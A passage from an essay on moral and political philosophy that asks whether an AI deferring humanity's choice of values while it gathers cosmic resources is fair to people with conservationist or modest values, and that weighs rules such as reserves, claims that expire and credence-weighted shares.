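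Philosophers disagree about whether one kind of neutrality is enough. Tahzib (2019) argues that neutrality concerns a policy's consequences, its justification and the intentions behind it. If so, advocates of deferral can't answer a complaint about its effects just by showing that their reasons were impartial, but they don't have to make every value equally successful either.

### The dispute over primary goods

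John Rawls, from whom MacAskill borrowed the term "primary goods", faced a very similar complaint and is therefore the closest precedent. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society in what he called the original position. They don't know their talents, their social class or what they will want from life, so they need a way to compare sets of rules that doesn't depend on these things. Rawls supposed that they would prefer more primary goods to fewer, including liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

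In 1973, Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel separately objected that this starting point was biased. Money can be useful for almost any plan and still be far more useful for some plans than for others. Adrian Piper summarises both objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Schwartz argued that people who prefer more primary goods to fewer would help to create a society based on wanting more wealth, and that someone who then discovered she was a socialist would find it unacceptable. Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods counts against values that depend on how people live together. In a passage that Patten quotes, Nagel complained that Rawls had assumed a liberal, individualistic view on which the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path".

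The man who wants his grandmother's language to survive in her valley illustrates Nagel's point. Suppose the language will survive only if 300 people in the valley use it every day, and only 120 do. Doubling everyone's income helps a neighbour who wants to sail round the world, because she can buy a better boat. But the man's goal depends mostly on other people using the language. The extra money doesn't add any speakers, and it may reduce their number, because people who couldn't afford to leave the valley now can.

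Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) that a just society owes fairness to people, not to their conceptions of the good (their ideas of what makes a life worth living). People can form and revise such ideas, so a society doesn't wrong someone merely because her present aims are harder to achieve than her neighbour's. He also denied that wanting enough wealth to pursue one's aims is the same as wanting to be rich. Wealth can be collective, as when members of a religious order share the use of its property. He doubted that people should always regret the loss of ways of life that can't keep their followers under equal freedom.

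Rawls had already pointed out in his book that nobody has to accept a larger share. If someone finds out that she wants less, perhaps for religious reasons, she can refuse the rest.

Much of this reply carries over to deferral. The villager can't complain just because the utilitarian's projects flourish more than hers. If the AI protects the villager, gives her a fair share and lets her change her mind, it has treated her fairly as a person, even if fishing villages are a tiny part of the future.

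The point about refusing is weaker. Schwartz's socialist could give away all her money and would still live among people who want more. Similarly, someone who wants humanity to leave the moons alone can refuse any metal the AI offers her, and there will still be mines on the moons. Rawls's reply works best for goods that people receive separately, but accumulation on behalf of humanity as a whole changes a world they all share.

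His remark about ways of life that lose their followers also covers fewer cases here. It may apply to the valley's language, if the speakers leave because they prefer to live elsewhere, but not to a group that stays completely loyal to a moon and loses it because somebody else needed the metal.

Piper also says that Rawls's early critics treated the people in the original position as mature adults who will live on in the society they choose, and who can remember the choice and regret it. That may not be a fair way to read a thought experiment, but it describes deferral exactly. Real people would agree to wait, and many of them would later find out what they wanted and have to live with what the AI had done in the meantime. So the objection may be stronger against deferral than it was against Rawls.

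Rawls returned to the subject in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* to correct the impression that his view is arbitrarily biased towards individualism. He listed five ideas of the good that his view uses, only one of which is primary goods. Another is the good of a well-ordered political society, which people can only achieve together.

Rawls also never concluded that a society should keep gathering primary goods forever. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argued that each generation must save enough to help establish and maintain just institutions, but has no duty to keep adding to the total once those institutions are secure. He thought that great wealth could even get in the way of a good society. His list of primary goods therefore doesn't by itself justify unlimited accumulation, even though he thought that more of them were better for someone choosing in ignorance.

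### Does needing more give someone a claim to more?

The utilitarian could make the opposite complaint. The villager can have everything she wants with 1 unit of resources, while the utilitarian would need all 100 to get as much as the world can offer her. Perhaps fairness requires giving the utilitarian more, because otherwise she'll always be much further from her goal than the villager is.

Philosophers have discussed this as the problem of expensive tastes. In "What Is Equality?" (1981), Ronald Dworkin imagined a society that tries to make everyone equally satisfied. One member, Louis, deliberately acquires a taste for rare food and wine, so ordinary meals no longer please him. The society then has to take money from everyone else to make him as satisfied as they are. Dworkin thought this was plainly unfair, and he proposed that people should start with equal resources and pursue their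 ambitions out of their own share.

Applying the rule of equal satisfaction to the villager and the utilitarian makes Louis look modest. Let the villager receive $r_v$ units and the utilitarian $r_u$, with 100 units to divide. If the most the utilitarian could ever use is $M$ units, they are equally satisfied when

$$r_v = \frac{r_u}{M}, \qquad r_v = \frac{100}{M+1}.$$

If $M$ is 100, the villager receives 0.99 units and the utilitarian 99.01. Suppose astronomers discover that the world could one day contain 10,000 units, although there are still only 100 to divide today. This discovery alone reduces the villager's share to 0.01 units, and she loses almost all her villages. Under this rule, the utilitarian never has enough, and each discovery of more resources she could use increases her claim on what already exists.

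G. A. Cohen objected to Dworkin's view in 1989. Louis chose his expensive taste, but many people don't choose theirs, and Cohen thought that those who have such tastes through no fault of their own might deserve compensation. The utilitarian could say that she didn't choose her values either, since she was convinced by the arguments. But she doesn't regard her conviction as a misfortune and would be appalled by an offer to remove it, so it's hard to see why others should compensate her for it. Cohen, however, came to think that people can deserve compensation even for tastes they endorse.

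Her better argument is that she isn't asking for anything for herself. The resources would support billions of happy lives, and if she's right about ethics, those lives matter far more than who holds which values. Treating a moral view as a personal taste seems to miss its point. But this argument depends on her being right. If people have agreed to postpone choosing ultimate values until they have reflected, they can't give her most of the resources now on the grounds that her values are correct, and need alone doesn't entitle her to more.

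Cheap tastes raise the opposite problem. Dworkin also imagined Jude, who wants very little and therefore receives less money than anyone else in the society that equalises satisfaction. Then he reads Hemingway, wants to travel to watch bullfights, and asks for more money, though he would still have less than everyone else. It seems unfair to refuse him just because he used to be easy to please.

The villager is in Jude's position. Epsilon-magnanimity would give her only enough to satisfy her current wants. But the main argument for deferral is that people don't yet know what they want. After a century of reflection, she may still care only about her coast, or she may want to restore every coast on Earth. Giving the utilitarian a hundred years to change her mind while taking the villager's present wishes as final treats them unequally. The villager therefore has some claim to a share she can't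 yet use, even if its growth is worth nothing to her by her present values.

### When restraint counts as a catastrophe

The definition of what people are trying to avoid can also introduce a bias. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable" development. One of his four forms of catastrophe is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity could stagnate because civilisation collapses and never recovers, or because technology levels off permanently. Someone who wants humanity to renounce such capabilities for ever therefore wants something that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

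In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this one of their main objections to the field that grew up around Bostrom's work. They point out that the definition covers both a nuclear war that soon wipes everyone out and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. They think most people would find it strange to treat these as morally equivalent. They call the outlook behind the definition the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to total utilitarianism, a strong concern for the very long term, and transhumanism, which values exploring ways of life beyond the human. In the survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and total utilitarians would be a much smaller group.

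Cremer and Kemp add that an unpopular view can still be true. Putting two outcomes in one category also doesn't make them equally bad, just as a doctor can call two diseases fatal without thinking them equally painful. For a total utilitarian, though, extinction and a billion good years on Earth are close in value compared with what was possible. Suppose ten billion people live on Earth at a time, each for a century, for a billion years. That makes $10^{17}$ lives. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate by Bostrom that the accessible universe could support $10^{58}$ happy simulated lives, so the billion good years would contain one part in $10^{41}$ of the possible total. The definition doesn't require anyone to make this calculation, but it fits the people who would make it much better than it fits the villager.

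Others have noticed the same gap. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most ethical views would prioritise preventing extinction, but that the priority of preventing stagnation depends much more on what someone considers a desirable future. CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, says Bostrom's 2002 definition seems to imply that people should treat any social movement that would hold back techno-utopian ends as an existential risk. A campaign to leave the solar system alone would then count as an existential risk, as asteroids do.

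One reason to avoid stagnation also doesn't depend on wanting a larger future. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Wolfendale describes two arguments MacAskill makes against stagnation. The first is that stagnation wastes potential. The second is that a society may be unable to sustain its present level of technology, for example because it relies on fossil fuels, so standing still could lead to collapse and even extinction. The conservationist can accept the second argument because it concerns safety, but like other arguments from safety, it doesn't support developing as far as physics allows.

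Later writers tried to avoid Bostrom's commitments by using more abstract terms. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he wants people to make themselves safe first and then work out what that potential is during a long reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They add that people presumably want to preserve only the options they consider valuable, since the concept assumes that humanity should avoid dystopias. Some moral choices therefore have to come before the reflection, so the plan can't follow quite the order Ord describes.

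This is right, but how much it matters depends on which option is ruled out. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, so ruling it out early settles very little. People are likely to disagree deeply about permanent restraint, however, and ruling it out settles that question.

Cremer and Kemp also note in Bostrom's favour that his definition explicitly refers to technological maturity, so a reader who disagrees can see what to reject. A definition in terms of "value" or "potential" looks neutral but can contain the same assumptions, and a researcher may include them without noticing.

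### Can people still renounce power later?

The natural defence of Bostrom's definition is that it concerns what people are able to do rather than what they do. A society that could mine every moon and chooses not to has still reached technological maturity, so Cremer and Kemp go too far when they write that, by his definition, humanity fails unless it fully exploits the matter available to it. On this reading, people can still renounce these powers, and the definition only requires them to reflect before they commit themselves. Someone who renounced these powers on everyone's behalf today would deprive the utilitarian of her future before anybody had learned whether she was right.

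This is a serious reply, and a permanent ban enacted now would indeed be the opposite of deferral. But people who want renunciation might want at least three different things, some of which would remain available longer than others. The reply treats these as a single option that remains available until people want it.

She may want all the moons left untouched. If the AI mines one a year, that option is lost in the first year, and people can't recover it later, however wise they become. If there are a hundred moons, by the fifty-first year people can no longer keep even half of them intact.

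Alternatively, she may want humanity to give up its power after acquiring it, as Prospero did. This remains possible, but it becomes harder as more people hold the power. Suppose $n$ groups each have the means to reshape the solar system, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to give them up for good. The chance that they all agree is $0.99^n$, which is about 37 per cent for 100 groups and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. A treaty could improve the odds, because many groups might agree on condition that the others did. A single AI that held all the power in trust could also give it up in one step, but some of the people who most want humanity to give up its power would object to putting so much of it in one place.

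Even people who successfully renounce expansion and destroy their mining fleet still know that they could build another, and their descendants may do so. Once the AI brings humanity to technological maturity, someone who wants humanity to live without that temptation can no longer get what they want.

Bostrom's categories make a lasting renunciation of expansion hard to classify, even after humanity reaches maturity. In his fourth form of catastrophe, humanity reaches maturity but later ruins its prospects. It is unclear whether people who permanently destroyed their ability to expand would be ruining their potential or using it wisely. The word "desirable" in his general definition allows for wise use, because if reflection shows that restraint is best, people lose no desirable development by choosing it. But that defence only works for people who have already reached maturity. A society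 that reflected equally well but stopped before then would still fall under permanent stagnation as Bostrom describes it.

A temporary pause on mining would treat the two sides more evenly, though the utilitarian might lose a lot from the delay. Anyone who says that deferral keeps renunciation possible has to specify what kind of renunciation they mean and how much the AI may build before people decide.

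### What would make it a victory?

An unequal benefit can fairly be called a "hidden victory" only if three things are true. The benefit to one side has to be foreseeable, because otherwise that side was just lucky. Somebody else has to suffer a loss, because a person who gains more than her neighbour hasn't defeated him. And the defence of the policy has to conceal either the benefit or the loss, because a victory won openly, such as a party winning an election on its published manifesto, isn't hidden.

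Whenever the AI accumulates resources, it foreseeably benefits scope-sensitive values. How much the conservationist loses depends on what we compare the outcome with. Suppose again that there are 100 moons and that a scramble between rivals would leave 10 intact. An AI that mines 40 while people reflect leaves her with 60, which is 50 more than the scramble would. But if the AI could have kept everyone safe by mining only 1, she has lost 39 moons unnecessarily.

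The second comparison seems the right one for judging the defence of deferral. Advocates ask people to accept the policy because it keeps them safe while they reflect, so people can fairly ask what it takes from them beyond what safety requires. Patten supports this with the example of a town that uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility. Anyone can take up lacrosse, but the town still makes people who don't care about it pay for other people's sport. Patten draws on Rawls's view that once a society has met the requirements of justice, those who want additional public goods should pay for them in proportion to what they gain. An AI's defences are like a fire service, which every household has reason to support, but resources the AI gathers in case somebody wants them later are more like the lacrosse facility.

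Someone with satiable values often loses nothing when others benefit more. If the villager's 1 unit is secure and she only wants to keep her villages, unequal benefit is not a victory over her. She does lose something if the guarantee is only a promise, if the AI spends her share on other people's projects, or if it assumes that she'll never want more than she wants today. A policy that openly specified her share and kept it safe would avoid these losses. The charge of hidden victory is therefore weak for the people critics mention most often, those whose wants are modest compared with galaxies.

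Local values are a mixed case. The defenders of the coast need the coast itself, so a fair share of distant resources would not make up for losing it to the AI's launch site. Counting only total resources would miss that loss. If the language in the valley dies because its speakers become richer and move away, growth has contributed to the loss, but so have the speakers' free choices, and ordinary economic growth has had the same effect for centuries. An advocate who promises that abundance will help whatever people value is still overstating the case, because abundance may lead people to leave the valley. This looks more like careless optimism than concealment, unless someone has pointed out the problem and the advocate keeps making the promise.

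The charge is strongest for people who want things left alone. Their loss is foreseeable from the start and grows with every moon the AI uses. Giving them resources can't make up for it if they want nobody to use those resources. Saying that the AI is only keeping humanity's options open hides this loss, because leaving the moons untouched was one of the options.

Patten's account limits what these people can demand, because he argues that a state has no reason to be neutral towards values that deny others a fair chance to pursue their own. Someone who insists that nobody may ever use any moon comes close to that limit, as does a utilitarian who insists on using all of them, but someone who wants half of them left alone does not.

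The loss is easier to see in some proposals than in others. A conservationist can tell from Bostrom's phrase about control over nature that he isn't on her side, but MacAskill's talk of material abundance gives her less warning. This doesn't require bad faith, since writers who have never wanted a moon left alone can easily overlook people who do.

Patten's defence of neutrality suggests how advocates of deferral could be more candid. He admits that his principle rests on a particular liberal value, a fair opportunity for people to live by their own ideas of the good, so he can accept critics' point that this value isn't neutral. Advocates could likewise say that they value safety and reflection, and that they also want to gather resources in case people turn out to need them. In the example of the hundred moons, they would have to tell the conservationist that the AI will mine 1 moon to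 protect her and 39 more for people who may want the metal. She would probably still vote against the 39, but she would know that the proposal included them.

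## What rules could keep options open more evenly?

Telling the conservationist about the 39 extra moons would be honest, but she would still lose them. Rules about what an AI may gather, and when, could save some of them for her. Most such rules would make people with scope-sensitive values wait for resources or give some up, so it helps to know first how much the utilitarian would lose.

### The price of a pause

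The loss from delay looks enormous when counted in lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live on the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about $10^{13}$ stars. Bostrom assumed that one star could power $10^{42}$ computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain would take at most about $10^{17}$. The supercluster could then support $10^{38}$ simulated people at a time, so each century of delay loses about $10^{38}$ lives, or $10^{29}$ every second. If only biological humans count, and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

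Despite this apparent case for hurrying, Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If a region can support life for a billion years, settling it 10 million years late loses 1 per cent of its value, as much as adding one percentage point of existential risk would. Bostrom therefore estimated that lowering the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

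Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, measured a different loss. Space is expanding, so every year some galaxies pass beyond the distance that anything leaving Earth could ever cover, even at the speed of light. That distance is now 16.5 billion light years, measured in a way that factors out the expansion, and it shrinks by about one light year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is roughly

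$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16.5\times 10^{9}} \approx 1.8\times 10^{-10}.$$

Ord estimates it at about one part in 5 billion, or 3 galaxies out of 20 billion. He assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, but warns that this isn't settled.

Ord's figures also show how much we would give up through other kinds of restraint. The reachable galaxies contain at least $10^{21}$ stars, so the table lists a star system as one part in $10^{21}$ of the total.

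| What the utilitarian accepts | Share of reachable resources she loses |
|---|---|
| People leave the whole Solar System alone for ever | at most 1 in $10^{21}$ |
| Each of ten billion people gets a star system | at most 1 in 100 billion |
| Everyone waits a year | 1 in 5 billion |
| Everyone waits a century | 1 in 50 million |
| Everyone waits a million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| People leave 1 per cent of everything alone for ever | 1 in 100 |
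| People leave half of everything alone for ever | 1 in 2 |

She gains from a century's pause if it raises the chance of a good future, or improves what people do with it, by more than about 1 part in 50 million. She loses less by leaving the Solar System alone than by waiting a thousandth of a second, provided that nobody needs its metal to build the first ships. Leaving 1 per cent of everything alone for ever would lose her as much as waiting 50 million years. She can therefore be very generous with time and with particular places, but not with large fractions of the whole. That suits the villager and the bog's defender better than someone who wants as many moons as possible left intact.

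People who care most about those alive today may lose much more from a pause than others would. Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. This utilitarian has a strong reason to want new technology soon if present people could live long enough to benefit from the resources of other stars, because almost all of them would die during a century-long pause. A fair pause would therefore apply to claims on distant resources but not to medicine.

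### Five rules

Each of these rules deals with a different way in which deferral can become unfair.

| Rule | Who gains | Who pays | What enforces it | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI protects what people have and gathers nothing extra | Conservationists | People who could have used the extra resources sooner | Audits that match each use to a threat | Safety becomes an excuse for accumulation |
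| People with satiable values get their shares before growth begins | The villager | Anyone else who wanted those places | Property rights that the AI upholds | A small group loses its share as others grow richer |
| Reserves open only with broad consent | Conservationists | People who want to use the reserves | A voting rule and control over launches | Anyone may mine unless others stop them |
| Claims to new resources expire | People who decide late | Early claimants and patient savers | A registry that reassigns expired claims | An early lead becomes permanent |
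| Each moral view gets resources in proportion to credence | Views with wide support and modest stakes | Views with little support and huge stakes | Whoever measures credence and upholds trades | The largest stakes decide everything |

Under the first rule, the AI in the earlier example mines 1 moon instead of 40. The utilitarian may still get the other 39 later, so for now she loses only time. Deciding what counts as extra is difficult, because an AI's makers could describe almost any stockpile as insurance against a threat nobody has thought of yet. An auditor would have to ask which threat each mine is meant to guard against, and how many moons would be enough. The rule also limits only the AI, so private savers could keep increasing their share.

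Guaranteed shares can cover far more than the villager's present wants with little loss to the utilitarian. Even a thousand star systems for each of ten billion people would reduce the utilitarian's resources by at most 1 part in 100 million, about the same loss as a fifty-year delay. The guarantee would still have to specifically include the villager's coast and take effect before growth weakens her bargaining position.

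A reserve shifts the default in the conservationist's favour. If it holds 50 of the 100 moons, she starts with 50 intact moons and can bargain from there.

The chance that a reserve opens depends heavily on how many groups have to agree. Suppose 20 groups vote, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is about 12 per cent, while the chance that at least 15 agree is about 99 per cent. The number of votes matters too, because one successful vote is enough to open the reserve, and people can't restore a moon once they have mined it. If a yearly vote has an independent 1 per cent chance of success each time, the reserve has about a 63 per cent chance of opening within a century. Requiring two successful votes in a row would cut that to about 1 per cent.

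### Claims that expire

Governments may soon have to decide how long a claim to something in space should last. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect decisions on asteroid mining rights before long and think these could set precedents for much larger claims. The restrictions they list include a ban on owning or using space resources, a requirement for United Nations approval, and widely endorsed norms. They also think the field is so neglected that only a fairly small community of experts would need convincing of how much AI changes the prospects for settling space.

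A time limit is milder than a ban. Someone could claim an asteroid for fifty years, say, and then hand it back for others to use. The slow economy described earlier illustrates the possible effect on shares. Savers there start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and own half of it after about 239 years. If all holdings went back to their original shares every fifty years, the savers would never own more than about 2.6 per cent.

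In the fast economy, where the savers' wealth grows at 50 per cent a year, the same fifty-year limit would let them reach about 93 per cent before each reset. Keeping them near 4 per cent would require a limit of about ten years. These figures also overstate the rule's effect, since a limit on new claims wouldn't affect the machines and savings that people had already built up from old ones.

Claims that expire can be bad for conservationists. Suppose a miner could take 10 units a year from a moon for ten years, or strip it in five years and get 70 units in total. An owner would mine slowly and get 100. A tenant with a five-year claim would get only 50 by mining slowly, so she would strip the moon. Time limits therefore need a second rule about the condition in which people return what they borrowed, though no mine could meet a strict version of that rule.

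The rule wouldn't work for other galaxies either. They are typically millions of light years apart, so a fifty-year claim to one would expire long before anybody arrived. Ord also calculates that a ship could go only half of the reachable 16.5 billion light years and still return or send a report home. The space within that distance is an eighth of the reachable volume. No authority on Earth could ever learn whether settlers in the other seven eighths had kept to the terms, so any limit would have to travel with them, perhaps in the goals of the AI systems that run the ships.

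### Moral views as property owners

The last rule in the table comes from the philosopher Harry Lloyd. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a banker who plans to give away most of what she earns. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks it appropriate for her to split the money 60–40. Maximising expected choiceworthiness almost never gives that answer. Suppose each theory says that a dollar does five times as much good for its favourite cause as for the other. If she gives $h$ per cent to health, the expected value is

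$$0.6(100+4h) + 0.4(500-4h) = 260 + 0.8h,$$

so she should give everything to health.

Lloyd instead treats each theory as a person who owns a share of the resources equal to the credence in it. The owners can spend their shares, trade them or make contracts. In one example, two theories own 50 units of resources each and can buy goods X, Y and Z. The first values them at 10, 9 and −10 per unit, and the second at −10, 9 and 10. If each buys its favourite, both end up with 0, because each loses as much from the other's purchase as it gains from its own. If they agree to buy only Y, both get 900.

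Lloyd selects the owners' deal from the efficient agreements that leave nobody worse off than having no deal. Each owner ranks these agreements, and the one whose worst ranking by any owner is best gets chosen. Because this method uses only rankings, it doesn't require comparing the size of the utilitarian's gains with the villager's.

Suppose the resources are 100 moons, and the credences are 50 per cent in the villager's view, 30 per cent in the conservationist's and 20 per cent in the utilitarian's. The conservationist owns 30 moons and can leave them alone. The utilitarian owns 20. The villager needs 1 and has 49 to trade or give away, so between 30 and 79 moons stay intact, depending largely on what the other two offer her. This may be the least favourable of the five rules for the utilitarian, who starts with a fifth of the moons. Under expected choiceworthiness, a credence of 2 per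 cent could have won the utilitarian nearly all of them.

Lloyd designed the approach for one uncertain person. To use it for a whole society, somebody would have to decide whose credences count. If digital minds count, a group of them could raise the average credence in its view by copying itself.

Credences may also change while people reflect, and Lloyd would then recalculate the shares, because he thinks it inappropriate for "the dead hand" of someone's past beliefs to govern them. Recalculating fits the purpose of deferral, but it can't restore a mined moon. If credence in the conservationist's view rises from 30 to 60 per cent after the other owners have mined their 70 moons, she is entitled to 60 intact moons, but only 30 are left. The owners would therefore have to avoid irreversible uses until credences had settled, which amounts to putting most of the moons in a reserve.

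### Caps on what AI may use

Some economists want to limit AI's use of resources much sooner. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI would be much more dangerous in an economy that aims at endless growth than in one that aims to provide enough for everyone within the planet's ecological limits. They draw on post-growth economics, whose supporters think rich countries should stop treating growth in output as a goal. One of their policies is a cap on the energy or materials that people may use. For AI, this could mean limiting data centres' energy use or setting "compute budgets".

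O'Neill and colleagues favour caps partly because of the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more, so its total energy use may not fall. They also suggest taxes on environmental damage, but a cap would probably work better over the long term. Suppose the tax on mining a moon is 90. A miner who would gain 50 leaves the moon alone. If AI later makes the same moon worth 1,000 to her, she pays the tax and mines it, whereas a cap of ten moons still allows only ten.

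The reasons behind the proposal apply less well here. O'Neill and colleagues point out that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which it can develop safely on Earth, and that extra income does little for people whose needs are met. But mining a lifeless moon destroys no ecosystem, and a total utilitarian wants resources for new people more than for those who already have enough. An energy cap also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants humanity to renounce power, because better chips and programs could make an AI far more capable with the same energy.

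Besides caps, O'Neill and colleagues want AI to practise "satisficing", meaning that it meets several separate thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. This is compatible with deferral if it is a temporary limit on an AI's behaviour, but making it a permanent goal would settle the choice of values in favour of satiable ones. They want communities to decide democratically how much is enough, but this assumes that some amount is enough, which a total utilitarian denies.

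### Rivals and enforcers

So far, the estimated loss from a pause has included only what people lose to the expansion of space. That makes sense if everybody waits. But if one group waits and another doesn't, the second may take whatever the first was saving. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this happening during a century's pause, the utilitarian's expected loss from it is 50,000 times the loss from expansion. The strategy-stealing argument doesn't solve this problem, because the patient group would have to copy a strategy it has promised not to use.

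Competition also undermines the rule against gathering anything extra. Suppose an AI can defend its people with a tenth of its rivals' resources. If the rivals start with 10 moons, it needs 1. If they double their holdings every year, after three years they have 80 and it needs 8, leaving hardly any unclaimed. The AI has kept to the rule throughout, but the conservationist has still lost nearly everything. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar problem with digital workers: places that protect them from mistreatment may lose out to places that don't.

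A limit therefore has to bind nearly everyone, and someone has to enforce it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it might even be better to develop AI in a way that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if coordination seemed about to fail catastrophically. But an actor with that much power could also take the villager's guaranteed share, and people who object to anyone having such power would already have lost what they wanted. O'Neill and colleagues prefer polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority share the task. This reduces the danger from any one centre, though a single careless one might be enough to let a self-replicating probe escape.

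How powerful the enforcer must be depends on what it has to prevent. Stopping unauthorised launches from one solar system would be a difficult but limited task. Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would require stopping every important change on Earth, which would take more power.

### Hanson's objection

Supporters of a long reflection have suggested it could last from centuries to a million years. Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, replies that in ordinary life people make many small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades these add up to changes too broad to reverse in practice. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

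He adds that a society can't keep its values fixed while it discusses them. People who grew up in a static world devoted to philosophy would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it indefinitely.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a related doubt about whether people would reason well in such a world. Physical constraints give people information and reward those who use it, so removing those constraints might make people worse at finding the truth. The post's example is Japan, which isolated itself for centuries and, as far as the author knows, produced no great advance in that time.

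These objections are strong against freezing a whole society, but much weaker against limiting claims on distant resources. Under such a limit, people could still change their cities, religions and technologies, and would have plenty of practical problems to keep them sharp. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant defends a reflection that allows changes that are very hard to reverse and forbids only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answers that with enough effort people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so the line may be hard to draw. It is easier to draw for galaxies, because nobody can catch up with a probe that left a century ago at nearly the speed of light.

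Another participant doubts that people would accept a ban on living past 120 while philosophers spent millennia deciding whether living longer was wise, but thinks it may be possible to delay technologies that are very expensive and offer individuals no clear benefit. Settling distant galaxies fits that description today, though it may not once people are rich enough to want their own galaxies.

Hanson's point about vetoes applies to reserves. If a reserve lasts until a broad majority opens it, the conservationist wins when people can't agree, but if it lapses after a century unless a majority renews it, the utilitarian wins. Any rule for handling disagreement favours one side, because the moons must be either used or left alone in the meantime. A reserve that nobody could ever open would settle the question of values permanently.

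They might still reach a compromise because they have different attitudes to time. Suppose that, unless people agree otherwise, 1 per cent of what remains in a reserve becomes available every century. About 90 per cent is still intact after a thousand years and 37 per cent after ten thousand. The average wait is ten thousand years, so even if the reserve held everything within reach, the utilitarian would lose only about 1 part in 500,000 through the delay. A conservationist who mainly wants the night sky to look the same for her descendants over the next thousand years would get most of what she wants. One who wants the moons left alone for ever would eventually lose almost all of them, unless she persuaded people to vote for a permanent reserve.
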